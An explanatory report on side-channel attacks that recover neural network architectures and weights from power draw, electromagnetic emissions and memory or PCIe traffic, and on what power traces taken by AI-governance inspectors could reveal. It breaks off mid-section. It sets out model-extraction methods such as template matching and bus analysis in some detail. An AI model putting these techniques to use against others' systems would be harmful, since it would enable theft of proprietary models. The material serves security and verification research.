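# Power and electromagnetic side channels that reveal neural network architectures, and what they imply for inspectors' power traces

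## Side channels and the power trace an inspector would take

A side channel is a physical or timing by-product of a computation from which an observer can infer something about the computation. The current a chip draws, the heat it produces and the weak radio signals it gives off all vary with the work it is doing. Cryptographers have studied this effect since the 1990s because power measurements can expose a cipher's secret key even when the cipher is mathematically sound. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks* (Méndez Real and Salvador, 2021) describes how researchers applied the same techniques to neural networks from 2018 onwards and recovered both the networks' designs and the numbers inside them.

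These signals may also be useful in arms-control-style inspections. If governments agree to limit the training of powerful AI systems, an inspector could record a power trace, which shows the power that chips in a data center draw over time, and compare it with what the data center's operator claims to be running. A trace that helps to check compliance might also reveal a design that the operator wants to keep secret. Whether it would depends a good deal on how and where the inspector measures.

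### What an architecture consists of

A neural network is a calculation done in layers. In the simplest kind, each layer consists of units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds the products and another number called the bias, and applies a simple non-linear function, the activation function, to the sum. One common activation function, ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero. Training sets the weights and biases, while the developers choose the architecture, which consists of the number, types, order and dimensions of the layers and the activation functions they use. Méndez Real and Salvador call these choices macro-parameters to distinguish them from the weights and biases.

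A small convolutional network, a type used mostly for images, can classify handwritten digits from grey pictures of 28 by 28 pixels. The first layer slides eight small grids of weights, called kernels, across the picture. Each kernel is 3 by 3 and needs nine multiplications at each of the 784 positions, so the layer needs 56,448 in total. A pooling layer then halves the height and width by keeping only the largest value in each two-by-two block. The second convolution has 16 kernels, each 3 by 3 and spanning all eight pooled maps. It needs 225,792 multiplications, four times as many as the first. After another round of pooling, a fully connected layer links the remaining 784 values to ten outputs, one per digit, with only 7,840 multiplications.

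These counts are why an outsider can hope to learn an architecture. The layers contain different amounts of work, so on a given chip they take different amounts of time and load it differently, and they run in the same order for every picture. Retraining the network changes its weights but not the counts. The weights affect power much more faintly, through the values the chip multiplies. Attackers try to recover the weights with correlation power analysis, which tests many guesses at a secret number against the power measured over many runs.

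Large language models use another architecture, the transformer. Text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token becomes a list of numbers whose length is the model's width. Every layer then has two parts: attention, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Designers also choose how many parallel copies of the attention calculation to run, and some divide the feed-forward block into "experts", only a few of which run for any one token. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, experimented with a small transformer with 8 layers, a width of 1,024 and 168 million parameters. In the textbook design, each layer has about 12 times the square of the width in parameters, or 12.6 million for this model. The eight layers would then hold about 100 million parameters,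 and the tables that turn tokens into numbers and back would hold most of the rest. Since the layers usually repeat one pattern, an outsider needs to find only a handful of numbers to describe most of a transformer's design.

Developers of commercial networks keep these details confidential because good designs are hard to find and a competitor could copy them. Méndez Real and Salvador consider a buyer who legally owns a device with a trained network inside and wants to know how the network works. They also note that partial knowledge of a network can make later attacks easier, such as an attempt to recover the private images that a hospital feeds into it. None of this applies to open-weight models, whose developers publish the architecture along with the weights.

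### Inference and training

Inference, or running a trained network, has two phases for a language model. During prefill, the chip can process all the tokens of the user's prompt in parallel, so its arithmetic units stay busy. During decode, it generates the answer one token at a time and has to fetch the weights from memory again for each token, so the arithmetic units spend much of their time waiting. The same network on the same chip therefore draws power differently in the two phases.

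Training repeats a single step thousands or millions of times. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, divide the step into three phases:

- The forward pass runs a batch of examples through the network, much as inference does.
- The backward pass works from the last layer to the first and computes gradients, which show how the network's error would change if each weight changed slightly.
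- The optimizer update uses the gradients to adjust the weights.

Inference has no backward pass and no update. Gargiulo and Kulp expect memory speed to limit the update, so that it draws less power than the other phases, and their recordings show it as a brief, deep dip in power. When many chips train one model together, they also have to exchange gradients before each update. The whole cycle repeats at a rate called the training run's iteration cadence.

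### Why computation shows in power

A chip's power has one part that depends on its activity and another that does not. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, start from the standard formula:

P = αCV²f + P_stat

P is the power in watts. C is the total capacitance of the chip's logic, or the charge its circuits hold per volt. V is the supply voltage, and f is the clock frequency in ticks per second. The activity factor α is the fraction of C that switches on a given tick. P_stat is static power, which comes from current leaking through the transistors whether or not they switch.

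The first term arises because the supply charges a circuit each time it goes from 0 to 1, and the charge drains away when it goes back. A chip that multiplies large matrices switches a large share of its logic in every clock cycle. When it waits for memory, that share, α, falls, and so does the power. Voltage matters more than the other quantities because it is squared, so lowering it by 10% cuts the first term by 19%.

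Kimpson and colleagues then restate the formula in terms of operations. If a chip completes N operations per tick, it performs F = Nf operations per second, and its power becomes

P = rF + P₀, with r = α(C/N)V²

where r is the energy cost of one operation and P₀ covers static power and overheads such as cooling. The clock frequency has dropped out of r, so by this formula an operation costs the same energy at any clock speed, provided that the voltage stays put. But r is far from constant. It depends on the values that the chip multiplies, on the numeric format, and on where in memory those values sit. For an older generation of chips, Kimpson and colleagues cite costs from 0.03 to 100 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation.

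A single power reading is therefore consistent with many different computations. A compute load of 100 watts could mean a trillion operations a second at 100 picojoules each, or ten trillion at 10 picojoules each. This makes it difficult for an inspector to determine how much computation took place. It is less of a problem for someone trying to identify the architecture, because a trace also shows the order, length and relative height of the rises and falls in power, which are affected by the network's layers.

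Current can be measured without cutting into a wire. A current produces a magnetic field proportional to its strength, and when the current changes, the field induces a voltage in any nearby coil. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a Rogowski probe, a flexible coil that closes around a cable, around the supply conductors of one NVIDIA H200, a data-center GPU. (GPUs are the most common accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of neural networks.) The probe measured fluctuations from 34 hertz (cycles per second) to 30 megahertz. It could not measure steady current, so its traces show changes in the load but not its absolute level.

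Fast-changing currents also emit radio waves, because the wiring of a chip and its board acts as a set of small, unintended antennas. Close to a small loop of current, the magnetic field weakens with the cube of the distance, so a probe at the chip's surface (a near-field measurement) can pick out one region of the chip. Radio waves weaken more slowly, in inverse proportion to distance, so an antenna a metre or more away (a far-field measurement) may still pick up a signal, though mixed with emissions from other equipment in the room.

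### Sampling rate

A meter or probe can accurately record only fluctuations slower than half its sampling rate, the number of readings it takes per second. This ceiling is called the Nyquist limit. Kimpson's equipment took 199,808 readings per second, which puts the limit just below 100 kilohertz. Unless a filter removes them first, faster fluctuations appear in the recording at a false, lower frequency, an error known as aliasing. For example, a ripple at 150 kilohertz would appear in Kimpson's data at about 50 kilohertz. The equipment had no such filter. Kimpson estimates that aliasing had little effect during training, adding at most 0.32% to the variance of the recorded signal, but that on an idle chip the aliased part could be up to 13 times as large as the real one.

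If one layer of a network runs for 50 microseconds, Kimpson's equipment would take ten readings in that time, and Gargiulo and Kulp, who sampled ten million times a second, would get 500. A GPU also reports its own power and temperature through its software. According to Gargiulo and Kulp, this telemetry updates only tens of times a second. At 20 updates a second, each value would cover the time taken by a thousand such layers.

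### Where the observer measures, and what the observer already knows

The studies measure at four places, listed here from the chip outward: the surface of the chip, the cable that supplies one board, the rack (a cabinet that holds many servers), and the supply of the whole facility. Kimpson, Gargiulo and Kulp all put their probes at the board's supply cable. Each step outward adds more equipment to the reading. A facility meter measures thousands of accelerators together with ordinary processors, network switches and cooling, so anyone interested in the accelerators alone has to estimate the rest and subtract it.

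Measuring a whole data center's power would, however, cost less than measuring each chip's. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) think that a few standard electricity meters might be enough for a whole data center, whereas precise readings of individual chips could require redesigning the servers to add a component between each chip and its power supply.

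Prior knowledge can matter as much as the quality of the trace. Attack studies differ in what the attacker knows in advance, which often includes the hardware, the input dimensions, or a list of candidate networks.

An attacker who knows the hardware can buy the same device and first run known networks on it to learn how each type of layer appears in a trace. This is called profiling. In the strict form that Méndez Real and Salvador describe, it requires an exact copy of the target and full control over what the copy runs.

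Knowing the input's dimensions helps an attacker infer a layer's size from the amount of work it performs. In the digit network above, suppose the attacker has worked out that the first layer performs 56,448 multiplications with 3-by-3 kernels. If the picture measures 28 by 28 pixels, the layer must have eight kernels. If the attacker does not know the picture's size, the layer could also have 32 kernels and a 14-by-14 input, which would take the same number of multiplications.

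An attacker with a list of candidate networks only has to recognise the right one, which is much easier than reconstructing a network. An attack can be highly accurate at picking the right design out of 20 well-known ones and still reveal little about an unpublished design. Results of this kind are the least worrying for an operator with a new architecture to protect.

### Why inspectors might want a power trace

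The largest training runs occupy thousands of accelerators for weeks or months, which gives governments something physical to inspect. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a system for verifying rules on such runs, such as a requirement to get approval before training above a certain amount of computation. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights held in its memory, the operator would keep records of every training run, and inspectors would check a sample of chips against those records, without relying on power traces. Shavit also asked that the system not carry a high risk of leaking the operator's weights, training data or hyperparameters, a term that usually includes the architecture.

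Shavit acknowledged two problems that help explain the later interest in meters. First, an operator with unlimited physical access to a chip can undermine the mechanisms that authenticate its logs, although inspectors may find the damage afterwards. Second, accelerators also do other work, such as climate modelling. Shavit saw no straightforward way to tell whether a chip was training a network or doing something exempt from the rules, so some fraction of the chips would have to go unmonitored.

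Gargiulo and Kulp note that an operator who controls the software can forge telemetry, or replay readings from permitted work while something else runs. A sensor outside the chip offers some help with both, because its readings reach the inspector without passing through any chip or program that the operator controls. Kimpson and colleagues list several such sensors, including a meter on the power feed, an antenna, a microphone and a thermal camera beside the rack.

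Baker and colleagues include such sensors in a scheme of six "layers" of verification, each meant to provide largely independent evidence of compliance. One layer uses security features inside the chips. Two use devices outside the chips: taps on the network that connects them, and analog sensors that record power and similar quantities. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programs, staff interviews, and national intelligence agencies. Much of the sensors' appeal is that they can be added to existing data centers. However, Baker and colleagues say that the technical layers could probably be circumvented until research on them has made substantial progress. As of November 2026, Kimpson still described agreements on AI compute as yet to come, which suggests, though it does not prove, that no agreement in force gives inspectors this kind of access.

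Others are cautious about what power readings can show. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) include energy monitoring among ten methods, but warn that coarse readings of a facility's consumption may catch only large violations. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think it would probably be difficult to classify a chip's work from its power use when a state is trying to deceive inspectors. They consider it more feasible if inspectors have temporary access to the operator's code and can use it to record correctly labelled examples of the work.

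An inspector would have to record different things for different checks. Baker and colleagues sketch three ways to do compute accounting, by which they mean checking that declared work explains nearly all the computation in a data center. The simplest is to count the hours during which chips are active and check whether the declared work, run efficiently, would have needed that many. Another is to estimate the number of operations from the power the chips drew over a period. The last is to compare each chip's detailed physical signature, such as its pattern of power over time, with the one the declared work should produce.

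These requests pose very different risks to the operator. Counting active hours takes little more than a record of when each chip was on, which seems very unlikely to reveal an architecture. The signature check needs the pattern of power draw over time, which can also reveal the architecture. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors examine the meters only on site and under supervision, and that equipment trusted by both sides do any confidential analysis. Supervision alone keeps copies of a trace from leaving the building but still lets the inspector see it, whereas an information barrier would show the inspector only an agreed answer, such as pass or fail.

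## Experiments that read memory and bus traffic

Most networks are too large for the memory inside an accelerator's processor. The processor therefore keeps the weights, and the intermediate results that pass from layer to layer, in separate memory chips and fetches them over a set of wires called the memory bus. A probe on the bus could record the address, size and time of every transfer, which is far more detail than a power trace contains.

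Encrypting the data often leaves the addresses visible, because the memory must receive an address for each read or write. *Reverse Engineering Convolutional Neural Networks Through Side-Channel Information Leaks* (Hua, Zhang and Suh, 2018) showed that an attacker could infer a network's structure from memory accesses and timing even when the accelerator encrypted its data.

### How traffic gives away a layer

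The boundaries between layers are fairly easy to find. During inference the chip only reads the weights, but it writes each layer's results to memory and then reads them back as the input to the next layer. A read from a region the chip has just written therefore marks the start of a new layer. If the chip reads a region it wrote several layers earlier, the network has a shortcut from that earlier layer to the current one.

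The volumes of data then narrow down the layer's dimensions. For example, a network might take greyscale pictures of 28 by 28 pixels, and its first layer might have 16 kernels, each 4 by 4, that move two pixels at a time (a stride of 2). Each kernel produces a map of 14 by 14 values. The attacker knows only the size of the picture, but sees the chip read 256 weights and write 3,136 values. This example assumes that every value takes one byte, that there are no biases, and that the chip does any pooling before it writes.

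If the layer has K kernels, each F pixels wide, and writes maps that are W values wide, then

W²K = 3,136 and F²K = 256

Only four values of K give whole numbers for both W and F: 64, 16, 4 and 1. A single kernel would have to produce a map 56 values wide, twice the width of the picture, so the attacker can discard it. If the kernels leave no gaps between positions, and any pooling halves the height and width, these designs remain:

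| Kernel size | Kernels (output channels) | Stride | Pooling | Maps written | Multiplications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 64 | 2 | yes | 7 × 7 | 50,176 |
| 4 × 4 | 16 | 2 | no | 14 × 14 | 50,176 |
| 4 × 4 | 16 | 1 | yes | 14 × 14 | 200,704 |
| 8 × 8 | 4 | 1 | no | 28 × 28 | 200,704 |

An attacker who knows roughly how fast the chip works can use the layer's running time to rule out both designs with a stride of 1, because they need four times as many multiplications as the other two. Timing cannot separate the remaining designs, so the attacker uses the next layer's memory traffic. Suppose that layer reads the 3,136 values along with 4,608 weights and writes 6,272 values. If the first layer had 64 kernels, the second would receive 64 maps of 7 by 7. The second layer's output maps should be no larger than that, so it would need at least 128 kernels to write 6,272 values. Each kernel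 would span all 64 incoming maps, so even kernels one pixel wide would need 8,192 weights in total. The chip read only 4,608, so the first layer must have had 16 kernels. A second layer with 32 kernels, each 3 by 3 and spanning 16 maps, then matches the traffic exactly.

### Hua and colleagues on a custom accelerator

This kind of reasoning does not always identify a single structure for a real network. Hua and colleagues applied it to AlexNet, a well-known image network, and were left with 24 possible structures. For example, AlexNet's second convolution has 256 kernels of 5 by 5, followed by pooling, but a layer with 64 kernels of 10 by 10 and no pooling would read the same 614,400 weights and write the same 43,264 values. The third layer is consistent with either version, since it could have 3-by-3 kernels after the first or 6-by-6 kernels with a stride of 2 after the second, but it rules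 out the reverse pairings.

Twenty-four candidates were few enough for Hua and colleagues to train, and the candidates' accuracy on test pictures ranged from about 46% to 59%. Someone who only wants a good copy could keep the best performer without learning which was the original. SqueezeNet, a newer network, has shortcuts and many more layers, and testing all the valid combinations would have taken too much computing. But it repeats one type of block, and when Hua and colleagues assumed that all the blocks were identical, only nine candidates remained. Large differences between the nine appeared after three passes through the training data, compared with about 70 in SqueezeNet's original training.

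The study also found that accelerators leak information about the weights if they save bandwidth by not storing zeros. ReLU turns negative sums into zeros, so the amount of data written shows how many of a layer's sums were positive. An attacker who can choose the inputs can infer information about the weights from how this number changes.

The target was an accelerator built for convolutional networks, which has simple memory traffic. The method works only if every intermediate result and every weight crosses the memory bus where the attacker can see it.

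### DeepSniffer on a GPU

That assumption does not hold for GPUs. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *DeepSniffer* that a GPU's caches, which hold recently used data inside the chip, absorb some of the traffic before it reaches the bus. Nvidia's software also has several ways of computing a convolution and may switch between them within one network. As a result, an attacker has trouble even counting the layers, let alone calculating their exact dimensions.

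Hu and colleagues borrowed a method from speech recognition, which similarly turns a noisy stream of sounds into words. They generated 8,500 random networks and recorded several features of each routine that the GPU ran, including how long it took and how much data it read and wrote. They then trained a neural network to translate these records into a sequence of layer types. It learned the features of each layer type and also which layers tend to follow each other. For example, fully connected layers rarely come directly after convolutions. Without this context, a version that judged each routine on its own got about 30% of them wrong on average, and more than half in deep networks.

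Hu and colleagues measured the full method's error by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct the predicted sequence, then dividing by the true sequence's length. The error was 1.7% for VGG19, a simple chain of layers, and 6.8% for ResNet152, which is much deeper and has shortcuts. For NASNet, whose connections are even more complex, it was 14.4%. None of these networks was in the training data, and the attacker did not need a list of candidates.

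The recovered dimensions were less precise. ReLU routines fetch nearly all of their input from memory, so their traffic gives a good estimate of how much data passes between layers, but not of how that data divides into height, width and channels. Hu and colleagues assumed square maps and a stride of 1, and chose at random among the dimensions that fitted. Even so, the rough copies helped in designing images to fool the original network. Images designed with copies of ResNet18 succeeded 75.9% of the time, compared with 43% for images designed with other members of the ResNet family and at most 25.5% with unrelated networks.

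Hu and colleagues emulated a memory bus probe with performance counters, which are tallies that the GPU, an Nvidia K40, keeps of its own activity. Kimpson and colleagues cite the study as evidence that snooped bus traffic reveals architectures, but it is more direct evidence of what the counters reveal. A physical probe would have its own difficulties, such as missed transfers. But when Hu and colleagues added random errors of up to 30% to their measurements, the average error in the predicted layers rose to only 16%, so some loss of measurement quality might not matter much.

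### Hermes on PCI Express

The attack that recovered the most information targeted a different connection, PCI Express (PCIe), which a server's main processor uses to send data and instructions to the GPU. In *Hermes Attack*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2020) considered a customer who buys a machine containing the seller's private neural network, opens it and inserts a commercial PCIe analyser. The link was unencrypted, so the analyser recorded the contents of messages as well as their size and timing, which makes this strictly interception rather than a side channel.

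The contents still needed a lot of interpretation, because Nvidia does not publish its command format and the traffic does not label the layers. Zhu and colleagues first profiled networks they knew on the same types of GPU to learn which GPU routine performs each type of layer, and where the command that starts it holds the layer's dimensions. They then recorded the traffic while the target network classified a single picture. Only 1% to 2% of the packets were useful. They followed the memory addresses in the commands to work out which layer fed which and to find the weights each layer used.

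The researchers tested three networks, with between 274,442 and about 15 million weights and biases, on three consumer GPUs. Each reconstruction took 5 to 17 minutes. Every reconstructed network had the same accuracy as the original on 10,000 test pictures. The copies lacked the originals' dropout layers, which are active only during training.

These were small networks even then. The analyser could store 4 gigabytes in each direction, slightly too little for a larger version of VGG16, because commands and packet headers added so much to its roughly 500 megabytes of weights. Zhu and colleagues expected an analyser with 64 gigabytes to be enough for the networks of the time. A language model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, would need 140 gigabytes before any overhead. A server that keeps its weights in GPU memory sends them over the link when it loads the model, so a recording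 that starts later would miss them.

### What changed after 2020

Later researchers extended the method to more hardware. *Revealing CNN Architectures via Side-Channel Analysis in Dataflow-based Inference Accelerators* (2023) reports the full recovery of well-known convolutional networks from accelerators that reuse data inside the chip, which reduces and rearranges their memory traffic. Less straightforward traffic therefore does not by itself protect the efficient hardware used in phones and cameras.

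Other researchers worked on hiding the addresses. Oblivious RAM, the general technique, disguises which memory locations a program uses, but Hu and colleagues estimated that it can raise memory traffic to as much as ten times the normal level, too much for a GPU. *Neural ORAM* proposes a version for neural networks with lower overhead, which shuffles data, randomises where it is stored and adds dummy accesses. In its evaluation, this added very little traffic and greatly increased the work needed for an attack like Hua and colleagues'. It is less clear how well it would protect against a method like DeepSniffer, which learns from noisy examples.

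Transformers have had much less attention. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025), a survey of some 30 to 40 studies, lists threats to transformers among the directions for future research. In principle, the arithmetic would be easier than for convolutions because there are no kernel sizes or strides to infer. In the textbook design, each layer has four attention matrices with width × width weights and two feed-forward matrices four times that size. For the small transformer in Kimpson's experiment, with a width of 1,024, these would appear as reads of 1,048,576 and 4,194,304 weights, and the square root of the smaller number is the width. In practice, software often merges matrices or splits them across several chips, so the attacker would have to work out how before calculating the width.

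### What an outsider can still reach

A probe on the memory bus is much harder to attach to a current data-center accelerator than to the K40. The K40's memory chips were mounted on the circuit board around the processor, and the wires connecting them ran across the board. Current accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits inside the same package as the processor, so reaching the wires means opening the package. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), an analysis of Nvidia's security design, reports that the company considers such attacks out of scope, meaning it does not claim to stop them. They may still be possible, but an inspector could hardly open packages across a data center, and an operator would be sure to notice.

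Sources disagree about whether data in HBM is encrypted. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) describes HBM encryption as a new feature of the B100, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. *CloakLM* (2026) describes the weights in both Blackwell and the earlier Hopper generation as unencrypted, with the hardware controlling only which programs may read them. Encryption matters a lot for keeping the weights secret but less for hiding the architecture, since encryption alone does not hide memory addresses or the volume of traffic.

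The links between chips are easier to reach, and encryption has made more difference there. Nvidia's data-center GPUs now offer a confidential computing mode, which is meant to protect a customer's data even from the company that runs the server. It encrypts the commands, GPU routines and data that cross PCIe, so the Hermes attack as Zhu and colleagues carried it out would no longer work. GPUs in the same server are also connected directly by a faster link, NVLink. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that encrypts both links. Accounts of Hopper conflict again, as *CloakLM* describes NVLink as encrypted and *Confidential LLM Inference* describes it as unprotected. The operator also has to turn the mode on. If it is off, a tap on PCIe could presumably still record much of what Zhu and colleagues recorded.

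Encryption also leaves the amount and timing of traffic visible unless the system pads its messages or sends dummy ones. *NVBleed* (2025) reports an attack through NVLink that used one virtual machine to identify which 3D graphics characters another was drawing. The attack ran in software, and the experiments covered only the first two generations of NVLink.

The server's main memory still sits in separate modules on the board, and Nvidia's threat model assumes that an attacker may have access to it. But when a server keeps its model in GPU memory, most of the traffic between layers never passes through main memory. A tap there would mostly capture the model as it loads, along with inputs and results, and confidential computing encrypts these too.

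### Why a power meter gives less than a traffic logger

A power meter records none of the quantities used in the calculations above. It does not record addresses, so it cannot show one layer reading what another has written, and it does not count the bytes transferred. Moving data uses energy, but the meter measures only the total for everything on the same supply, including arithmetic. An inspector with a power trace can try to recognise patterns in it, as later sections describe, but cannot write equations like those for W, F and K.

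The accelerator's own counters are closer to what DeepSniffer used. An inspector could use them to measure the volume of memory traffic without a probe, but the readings would come through hardware and software that the operator controls. Kimpson and colleagues say that trusting the readings would require verified monitoring software and tamper-resistant ways of reading the counters, neither of which exists yet.

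Proposed tools for inspectors include network taps, which log traffic between chips. How much a tap would disclose depends on which link it logs and whether that link is encrypted. A full log of an unencrypted PCIe link could contain the model's layer types, layer dimensions and weights. A log of unencrypted traffic between GPUs that share a training run could contain gradients and intermediate results.

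The volume of traffic on a link could reveal a model's size even if the link were encrypted. Suppose each GPU holds a full copy of the model and sends all of its gradients once per training step, at two bytes per parameter. Kimpson's transformer, with 168 million parameters, would then put 336 megabytes on the link every step. An inspector who knew the scheme could divide the number of bytes by two to get the parameter count. If the GPUs sent the gradients layer by layer, with pauses between layers, the sizes of the bursts could also show how the parameters were divided among the layers. With only daily totals, the inspector couldn't see the bursts and would need to know the number of steps that day to work out the parameter count.

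## Probe experiments on microcontrollers, FPGAs and edge accelerators

Without addresses or byte counts, an observer has to identify layers from the shape and timing of the signal. This is easiest with a near-field probe on a small chip that does one thing at a time. Under these conditions, researchers have recovered nearly complete architectures, first from microcontrollers (cheap single-chip computers used in products such as wearables and cameras) and later from a commercial Google accelerator.

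### Neurons and layers on a microcontroller

Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2018), in *CSI Neural Network*, attacked networks on two microcontrollers, an 8-bit ATmega328P and a more modern 32-bit ARM Cortex-M3. All the layers were fully connected, and the largest network had three hidden layers (those between the input and the output) of six, five and five neurons. They assumed an attacker who has the device and can feed it known inputs, but does not know the architecture or the weights.

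A microcontroller computes one neuron at a time. Multiplications and activation functions look different in a trace, so each neuron appears as a group of multiplications followed by an activation. Batina and colleagues could count the neurons by eye in the trace of a single inference.

The layers were harder to separate. Neurons in every layer perform the same operations, so Batina and colleagues found only faint signs of where one layer ended and the next began. They instead identified each neuron's layer from the values it processes. Neurons in the first hidden layer multiply the network's inputs, which the attacker knows, while neurons in the second multiply the first layer's outputs, which the attacker can calculate after recovering the first layer's weights. For each new neuron, the attacker uses correlation power analysis to test whether it belongs to the current layer or the next,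 and keeps the option that better predicts the signal. For example, if the first layer has six neurons, the signal from the seventh neuron should match the outputs of the first six better than the network's inputs.

Activation functions differ in how long they take. ReLU needs only a comparison with zero. Sigmoid and tanh, which squeeze any sum into the range from 0 to 1 or from −1 to 1, need an exponential and a division. Softmax, which turns the output layer's sums into probabilities, needs an exponential for every output neuron. Batina and colleagues made 2,000 measurements of each function with random inputs:

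| Activation function | Shortest time (microseconds) | Longest time | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5.9 | 6.1 | 6.0 |
| Tanh | 51.9 | 210.7 | 184.9 |
| Sigmoid | 152.2 | 222.1 | 189.1 |
| Softmax | 724.4 | 877.2 | 813.7 |

ReLU and softmax are easy to identify from their timing. The average times for tanh and sigmoid differ by only about 2% and their ranges overlap, so a single timing would often fit either. The attacker can still distinguish them by how the time changes with the input, since the pattern for tanh is more symmetrical between positive and negative values.

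The full attack works through the network from front to back. The attacker recovers the first layer's weights and number of neurons together, then identifies the activation function. This is enough to calculate the layer's outputs, which serve as known inputs for the next layer. Batina and colleagues report recovering weights to a precision of about 0.01. They say the effort grows only in proportion to the size of the network, though they tested no network with more than three hidden layers. However, simulations in *SoK*, a review of physical attacks on neural networks by Horváth, Lauret and colleagues (2024), suggest that errors in one layer's weights carry over into later layers and make this kind of extraction inefficient.

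To recover part of the architecture, this attack needs the weights, which it can only work out from known inputs. An observer who did not know the inputs could still count the neurons and recognise ReLU or softmax, but would struggle to divide the neurons into layers.

The 32-bit chip gave a noisier signal, so Batina and colleagues needed twice as many measurements, which took less than a minute longer. They report recovering the complete layout of the network with three hidden layers. However, *TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) describes their attempt to extract weights from this chip as unsuccessful. If that is correct, the layer boundaries are also in some doubt, because the boundary test uses the same correlations.

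Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2019) extended the work to convolutional networks in *CSI NN*, the version they presented at a security conference. They opened the chips' packages to get a better signal. They argue that the attack would also work on a closed package with suitable antennas, but they did not test this in the study.

### Building comparison traces during the attack

The Edge TPU is Google's accelerator for small devices. Google says it performs 4 trillion operations per second on about two watts, but has not published its internal design or instruction set. Kurian and colleagues assume that it has a grid of 64 by 64 multipliers. If so, it can do 4,096 multiplications at once, and an attacker has to recognise each layer as a whole instead of counting neurons one by one, as is possible on a microcontroller.

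Earlier attackers often did this with a classifier trained by profiling known networks. A layer's signal also depends on the layers before it, which makes this kind of classification harder. Kurian and colleagues demonstrate this with two small networks that have identical pooling-layer settings and take the same 28-by-28-pixel image as input. The first layer has 8 kernels in one network and 32 in the other, so the second network's pooling layer receives four times as many feature maps and its signal looks very different.

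An attacker who wants to prepare for every case therefore has to record every combination of layers. Kurian and colleagues list the following options for a single layer:

| Layer type | Settings that vary | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution | number of kernels, kernel size, stride, padding, activation function | 432 |
| Depthwise convolution | kernel size, stride, padding, activation function | 48 |
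| Pooling | block size, stride, padding, maximum or average | 48 |
| Fully connected | number of neurons, activation function | 5,000 |

Padding adds a border around a map so that the output does not shrink, and in a depthwise convolution each kernel covers only one input map. One layer can be configured in 5,528 ways, two layers in a row in about 30 million, and three in about 170 billion. Profilers have avoided this large number of combinations by considering only a few possibilities, so their classifiers fail on a network with settings that were not in the training data.

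TPUXtract records its comparison traces, called templates, during the attack, one layer at a time. The attacker first records the unknown network processing an input, then runs each of the 5,528 possible first layers on the same device to record a template for each. A program slides every template along the beginning of the unknown trace and calculates how closely the two match at each position. The best match identifies the layer's settings and where it starts, and the template's length shows where it ends.

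The attacker then keeps that first layer fixed and places each of the 5,528 options after it. Because the first layer is correct, all the new templates have the correct input dimensions for the second. The process repeats until too little of the unknown trace remains to contain another layer. Each layer adds to the number of templates instead of multiplying it, so a network with 28 layers needs about 155,000.

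TPUXtract can handle networks that nobody has recorded before because it compares the unknown network only with possible next layers, not with a list of complete networks. By contrast, Horváth and colleagues list twelve studies that aimed to extract an architecture but not weights or inputs, and five of those only ranked candidates from known designs. TPUXtract's published list of layers does not quite cover even the networks that Kurian and colleagues tested. ResNet-50 uses many 1-by-1 kernels, but the listed kernels are between 2 and 7 pixels wide, so the researchers presumably added to the list for their tests. They note that an attacker can extend it.

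The method took Kurian and colleagues about three hours per layer, nearly all of it spent generating templates. At that rate, a 28-layer network would take three and a half days, and the largest network they tested, with 242 layers, would take a month. They suggest trying the most likely layers first to save time. The attacker must also be able to run other networks on the device and choose the inputs, which requires more control than just listening to it. The attacker does not need to know the network's outputs.

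### What the 99.91% counts

TPUXtract recovers the type and order of the layers and all the settings in the table above, but not the weights. Kurian and colleagues report 99.91% accuracy across 18 Edge TPU networks that classify images, detect objects or track people's poses.

TPUXtract calculated errors much as Hu and colleagues did for DeepSniffer, but counted every setting rather than only the layer types. MobileNet V2, for example, has 308 settings in 63 layers. TPUXtract got one of them wrong, finding 963 neurons in a fully connected layer that has 965, for an accuracy of 99.67%. The average accuracy over all 18 networks was 99.91%.

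The figure is therefore the share of settings that the attack got right, not the chance of recovering a whole network without error. The attack recovered 14 of the 18 networks (78%) perfectly, and its mistakes on the others were small. The measure counts an estimate of 963 neurons instead of 965 as a full error, but a copy missing two neurons would probably work just as well for most purposes.

The accuracy figure also doesn't cover the connections between layers, which Hua and colleagues could read directly from memory addresses. Seventeen of the 18 networks contain layers that combine the outputs of two earlier layers, either by adding them or placing them side by side (concatenation). These layers have recognisable signals, and one of the two inputs always came from the layer immediately before. But the trace looked the same whichever earlier layer supplied the other input.

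Kurian and colleagues found a partial solution for additions. An attacker can test whether a layer is one of the inputs by setting its weights to zero and checking whether the signal from the addition weakens. They did not try to work out how an attacker would do this to somebody else's network. The test fails for concatenation, which only moves values and produces the same signal when they are zero. In calculating the 99.91%, the researchers assumed that the attacker would guess all these connections correctly. A wrong guess did not prevent the attack from identifying later layers, so the attacker would still get a correct list of layers but might connect them wrongly.

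### An FPGA that works on all its layers at once

An FPGA is a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure after manufacture, so it can hold an accelerator built for one particular network. In a dataflow accelerator, each layer has its own circuits and all the layers run at the same time. The first layer processes a later picture while the last layer finishes an earlier one, so their signals overlap in the trace.

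Lomet, Salvador and colleagues (2025), in *Side-Channel Extraction of Dataflow AI Accelerator Hardware Parameters*, attacked a fully loaded accelerator of this type running a five-layer network that recognises handwritten digits. The attacker already knew the network and wanted to find two of the accelerator's settings. The first was the folding, which is how many processing units work in parallel in each layer (one, two, four or eight). The second was the precision of the numbers (4 or 6 bits). Together, these settings gave eight possible configurations.

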